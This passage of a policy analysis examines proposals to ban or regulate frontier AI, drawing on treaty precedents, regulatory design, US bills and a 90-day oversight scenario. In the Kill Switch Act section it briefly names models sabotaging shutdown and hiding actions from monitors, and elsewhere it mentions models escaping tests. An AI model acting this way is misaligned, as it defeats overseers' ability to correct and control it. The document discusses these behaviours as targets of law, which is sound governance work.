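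None of these three proposals would forbid any training run. MIRI's drafters expect a treaty to develop in stages, beginning with joint declarations and exchanges of information. The proposals resemble that first stage, except that in the drafters' plan the United States and China lead it. Guterres's framework and the Manchester Compact could still bring both countries in, and even a weak agreement might create the inspectors and reporting channels that a stronger one would need.

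### What happened with nuclear and biological weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Miotti argues that a ban on superintelligence is possible, pointing out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation helps explain why nobody has, so this is a weaker precedent for a ban than the slow spread of the weapons.

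Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* counts the same history as a failure. Five countries officially had nuclear weapons when the treaty began, and four more have acquired them since, though one of the four, Israel, probably had them already. The article gives most of the credit for restraint to American power, since many allies decided against building a bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them. That is probably right about countries such as Japan and South Korea. But the treaty also gave inspectors the right to inspect facilities, and they now monitor more than 700. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and then joined the treaty in 1991.

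Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then got wider powers to search for undeclared sites in countries that agreed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and sanctions didn't stop it.

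The ban on biological weapons is a worse precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Still, no country now admits to having biological weapons, and even the Soviet Union felt it had to hide its program.

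AI shares features with both nuclear and biological weapons. Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, requires large buildings, a lot of electricity and equipment from a few suppliers. Research on algorithms is more like biology, where a small group can do dangerous work in an ordinary-looking building. A finished model is harder to control than either, because anyone who steals it can copy it in minutes. A treaty on training could therefore work about as well as nuclear inspections do, while a treaty on research might fail the way the biological weapons treaty did.

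Nuclear treaties could also tolerate some failure. The world survived North Korea's bomb, but if MIRI is right, a single superintelligence built in violation of an AI treaty could kill everyone.

### Objections to a ban

A long ban would delay whatever AGI could do for medicine and the economy. Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay has to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. If that chance is 10% and a ban would remove all of it, a ban of up to about 10 years would be worthwhile at the higher figure, which suits someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and one of up to 100 years could be at the lower figure, which gives more weight to future generations. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is far above 10%, so they would accept a much longer ban at either figure. The treaty would spare narrow medical AI, which reduces the loss,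 but a ban on more efficient chips could hold back scientific computing and other work that uses them.

A ban might also never end. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto any loosening of the limits, even if every other country thought it was safe. According to Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it. Governments would need an official institution to build it, and Ball thinks giving such power to the same bodies that control armies and police would be the worst possible way to do it.

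MIRI's conditions for lifting the ban include a globally monitored development project, so Ball correctly guessed that the plan leads to one. Researchers could gather some evidence from weaker models first. But MIRI argues that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in very advanced systems, so it is hard to see how work on weak ones could ever be convincing enough. Supporters of a ban need a better answer to this than they have given so far.

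Critics also fear that enforcing a ban for decades would require a police state. Governments have restricted human cloning without one, but cloning was never likely to make a country rich. The danger depends mostly on how much computing power AGI ends up needing. Governments can monitor data centers if it takes a huge one, but they would have to monitor everyone if a laptop were enough. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring home computers would be wrong, and they want to restrict research partly so that it never becomes necessary. They also argue that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That comparison is fair only if someone can control a superintelligence, and MIRI mostly argues that nobody could.

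The same disagreement affects what a government would gain by cheating. One that expects to control a superintelligence has a lot to gain by secretly building one while its rivals obey the treaty, unlike one that agrees with MIRI and expects to die with everyone else. So a treaty would be most stable if both governments were convinced of the danger, and inspections matter most when one of them has doubts. The Washington Free Beacon adds that countries already under constant cyberattack won't give up their best defensive tools. MIRI's draft would let them keep existing models but not train better ones, which an attacker outside the treaty could still do.

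Finally, a halt might end the investment needed to resume. Investors pay for data centers because they expect better models. If a ban lasted decades, they would put their money elsewhere, engineers would change careers, and restarting could take years even after somebody had solved alignment. Companies could still earn money from their existing models, though, and a slow restart would be safer than a sudden one. A more serious problem is that AI companies employ many of the people who work on alignment, so a halt could also weaken the research needed to end it. Governments would have to pay for that research, much as they did in the 1990s, when an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying all 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies $1 million a year to work on alignment would cost $5 billion a year, a small fraction of what those companies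 spend on data centers.

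## Can governments be made fast enough?

Legislators have several ways to speed up public regulation, and they have used most of them in other fields, though people who favor a slowdown, a self-policing industry or a ban often assume that it can't keep up with AI. These methods save time after Congress votes, mainly by letting the rules change without a new law, but they wouldn't make Congress vote sooner.

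### Laws that need less rewriting

Congress can put a general duty in a statute and leave the details to an agency. For example, the statute might require developers to contain dangerous models and let the agency decide each year what that takes. The agency's rulemaking would still be slow, but it wouldn't need a majority in both chambers whenever the technology changed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft along these lines. Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

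Legislators can also now pass a rule that takes effect only if AI becomes more dangerous. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany suggests triggers, which impose a requirement once models pass some benchmark, and sliding scales, which tighten a requirement gradually as models improve. Companies would know beforehand which rules each improvement would bring. Some already make similar if-then commitments, but Skladany notes that these don't bind every company, carry no penalties, and let each company decide what is safe enough.

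Choosing the trigger is difficult because tests go out of date and companies can game them. A legislature would do better to write a law that names the dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and lets an agency choose and replace the tests.

Rules for companies tend to last longer than rules for models. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which used a revenue threshold to help define a "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Once a company qualifies, officials don't need a new definition for each model, and the law can also cover the company's security and internal research. But a revenue threshold might never cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded with the plan of selling nothing until it had built superintelligence.

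An expiry date can help a bill pass, because legislators who have doubts know the law will end unless they renew it. In the June draft, the ban on state laws about model development would have lapsed after three years unless Congress reauthorized it (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). An expiry date is riskier for a safety duty, because the protection would end if Congress deadlocked over renewing it.

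### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline alone often fails. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents count, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint.

Kornbluh wants deadlines backed by default rules that take effect if an agency misses them, like those Congress set for hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by a series of dates. If the agency missed the last one, companies could no longer put the remaining untreated waste in landfills. Companies that might otherwise have delayed the rules therefore had a reason to help finish them, and the agency completed the last group in May 1990,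 just as the final ban was due to begin.

An AI law could work similarly. It might bar companies from using their most capable new models in research on successors until the agency published its safeguards. That default would burden companies even if the agency was merely slow, so Congress would have to choose one strict enough to matter but tolerable for a few months.

A default can also favor the industry. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal testing center would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it couldn't block one, and a developer could release its model if the center didn't finish in time. Companies would benefit from an understaffed center. If a missed deadline kept the model off the market instead, they would have a reason to lobby for a larger budget for the center.

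Emergency powers save the most time, and the US government has already improvised some. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. It cites two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. LawAI, a legal research group, also criticized a hurried federal response that relied on doubtful legal powers and gave the affected company no due process.

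The federal government can stop a model quickly, but it lacks a law that defines when it may do so, what evidence it needs and how a company can appeal.

### Licensed auditors and regulatory markets

Governments could also leave much of the detailed work to private regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark set out the best-known version of this idea in their 2023 paper on regulatory markets. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It then licenses private regulators that show they know how to achieve those results, and every AI company has to hire one. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checks their results and can revoke their licenses.

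This saves time because a private regulator can change its tests in a week and pay market salaries. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the government can't simply fund its own center to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet. The best independent testers are small groups such as METR, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give them a legal role and attract investment in better tests.

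But a company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest grade became nearly worthless. The government could prevent some of this by assigning the auditor and setting the fee. Accident rates are also a poor target when the accidents are catastrophes, since nobody can wait for enough of them to compare regulators. The government would have to judge private regulators by near misses instead, such as how often models escaped from tests.

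Some companies prefer a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. A similar body for AI might not survive a lawsuit if no government agency supervised it.

States have started building a market for independent AI audits. Illinois will require outside audits, California has passed laws to recognize and register auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study. In July, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent testing, but the House version has no such requirement. Mendelsohn (2026) notes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the provision will fail if the two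 chambers don't agree by January 5.

### The proposals on the table

Four American proposals from the second half of 2026 combine these methods in different ways.

| Proposal | Who decides | How fast | Main powers | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The secretary of homeland security | Rules within 90 days of passage; incident reports within 15 days | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident; fines of up to $20 million a day | In a House committee |
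| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Testers assigned by the government would check models | No dates yet | Civil penalties; emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| Senator Kelly's framework | Several federal agencies together | Hazard levels within six months | Federal examiners inside companies; no stated power to block a model | Outline only |
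| Report for Governor Newsom | The state of California | No dates yet | Immediate shutdown in an emergency; caps on recursive self-improvement | Recommendations |

Only the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a full legal text. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The secretary could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least 10 people or doing at least $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

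The bill has serious gaps. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only companies that offer the technology to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in a test, with an unreleased model. The posted draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain why the bill fits the breach so badly. The bill also requires that a company earned $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, this requirement could exempt a new model until the year after its release, unless the department fixed the definition by rule.

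The 90-day deadline is optimistic too. The department would act through its cybersecurity agency, the same one that spent years on the cyberattack reporting rule. The duty to keep a working off switch begins only when the agency issues its rule, and the bill has no default if the rule is late.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democrats' caucus. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

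The SAFE AI Act might fill some of these gaps, since its sponsors want checks before a company uses a model widely in-house. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises strong oversight with due process and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules. But the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

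Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from how the government handles nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. They would have to test the levels against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies while they built their models. Using existing agencies should be much quicker than hiring new staff, although agencies that share a job can spend months disagreeing. The plan's six-month limit is short by federal standards. Another proposal, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, allows 360 days just to recommend a permanent oversight system, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

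The California report goes furthest. Newsom's September order for the report revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Hadfield was one of the expert advisers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need tested plans for containing their models and shutting them down.

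Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On December 8, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on a bill to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would probably take effect in 2028. The legislature can make a bill take effect immediately only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

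Congress could still override California. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits and incident reports but bar states from adding new obligations in those areas. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that no new bill text has followed. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act defines an incident better than California's current law does, because a company would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

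Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Amodei's November proposals went further, since they would let the government block such a release.

### The first 90 days

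Suppose a company finishes training a model and finds in its first tests that it can break into well-defended computer networks without help. The company hopes to release the model in three months. The table compares the current, mostly voluntary rules with a law based on the California report. It assumes that California has already published its standards and approved auditors. The dates are illustrative.

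| Day | Voluntary rules | A law based on the California report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff tell their managers, and the company consults its own safety framework | The auditor sees the test results and tells the state |
| 3 | The company decides whether to tell any government | Officials decide whether this is an emergency and restrict use of the model in building its successor |
| 15 | Researchers may already be using the model to build its successor | Auditors test whether the company can contain the model and shut it down |
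| 30 | The company may offer the model for a voluntary 30-day federal review | A second team repeats the most important tests |
| 60 | The review ends, and the company can ignore the result | The state decides whether the safeguards meet its standards |
| 90 | The company releases the model, delays it or shelves it | The company releases the model with approved safeguards, or the restrictions continue |

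The federal review comes from Trump's June executive order, which Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as voluntary. California might also receive a summary of the company's risk assessment around day 90, because SB 53 requires one about every three months from companies that use their models internally.

A careful company might reach the same result with or without the law. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to. The law would matter most if the company and the officials disagreed, or if researchers started using the model before anyone had checked it. At the rate METR has recently measured, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 60% in 90 days, so a successor could be well under way by the time the federal review ended.

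The shutdown power might not help at first, because a dangerous ability in a well-contained model is probably not an emergency. To restrict the research, the state would need to use its power to cap recursive self-improvement. The Kill Switch Act would not apply, because the company hasn't sold the model and no covered incident has occurred.

The law's column also depends on work officials would have to do before day 1. If the state had no standards or approved auditors by then, the first 90 days under the law would look much like the voluntary version.

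### Staff, courts and presidents

Hiring is the most immediate limit. Most federal scientists can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market listing made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. Congress can exempt an agency from the normal pay scale, as it has done for financial regulators, but no agency could match that wealth. Some people will take a public job anyway because they care about the work. Licensed auditors could hire people who won't, but they would also compete with the government for staff.

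Kornbluh suggests giving an AI agency its own source of money, so that Congress can't defund it if its views change. Fees from the companies could pay for the agency, as they do for much of the FDA's drug program. But an agency that relies on an industry's fees may become too friendly with that industry.

The Supreme Court's recent rulings on agencies hurt some of these designs more than others. A broad duty now invites years of lawsuits over what it covers, unless Congress explicitly authorizes the agency to set hazard levels and block models. An agency head whom the president can fire may also hesitate to enforce the law, so enforcers outside the administration would help. Kornbluh suggests letting citizens and state attorneys general sue. State regulators avoid both problems, as long as Congress doesn't override their laws.

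A president could abuse an emergency power, or refuse to use it. The secretary of homeland security serves the president, and might shut down a company that had criticized the administration while overlooking the same fault in a friendlier one. The Kill Switch Act requires a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to an appeals court. But the order would stay in force during the appeal, which makes sense if a model is attacking hospitals but much less sense if officials are acting on a grudge. Kelly tries to limit abuse by restricting his examiners to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions.

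Refusal to act is harder to fix, and the current administration might never issue an order. Default rules and citizen lawsuits would help because they don't require the president to agree that there is a problem.

### Mistaken blocks

A fast regulator will also make mistakes. Suppose 2% of new models are truly dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones. If the regulator blocked every flagged model, about 84% of the blocks would be mistakes. This happens even with a fairly good test, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

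If officials blocked a model only when it also failed a second, equally accurate and independent test, they would block about 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones, so only 38% of the blocks would be mistakes. But about four dangerous models would get through, compared with two before. The second test would have to use different methods, since repeating the same test would often repeat its errors.

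This supports a short hold after the first failure and a longer block after the second. For an unreleased model, a two-week hold would do little harm. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks already use could do real harm, so the Kill Switch Act would have officials consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. A company could prepare for that move in advance.

### What each option requires of a government

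Slowing AI down, relying on audited companies and banning AGI would all depend on public officials, though on very different numbers of them.

| Option | What officials must know | What they must be able to do | Whom they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | When a company finishes a model, what the model helps to build, and how the company uses its computing power | Enforce and adjust waiting periods or caps, including inside companies | Auditors who can read computing records |
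| Audited delegation | What the auditors found, without redactions | License and dismiss auditors, and halt a company's work | Technical staff who can repeat some of the tests |
| Ban | Where the chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers are working on | Close data centers, prosecute violators and inspect sites abroad | Inspectors, investigators, intelligence officers and diplomats |

Audited delegation is the closest to existing law, since several states are already setting up systems for auditors. A waiting period would need only a little more, mainly a reliable record of when companies finished their models and which models their researchers were using. Caps on computing power would need much more detailed records.

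A ban would require by far the most from government. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The United States last created a Cabinet department after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the law in November 2002, and the Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies the following March. But that department mostly combined 22 existing agencies, with well over 100,000 employees. A department of AI would have very few trained inspectors to take over, so it would have to recruit and train most of its own.
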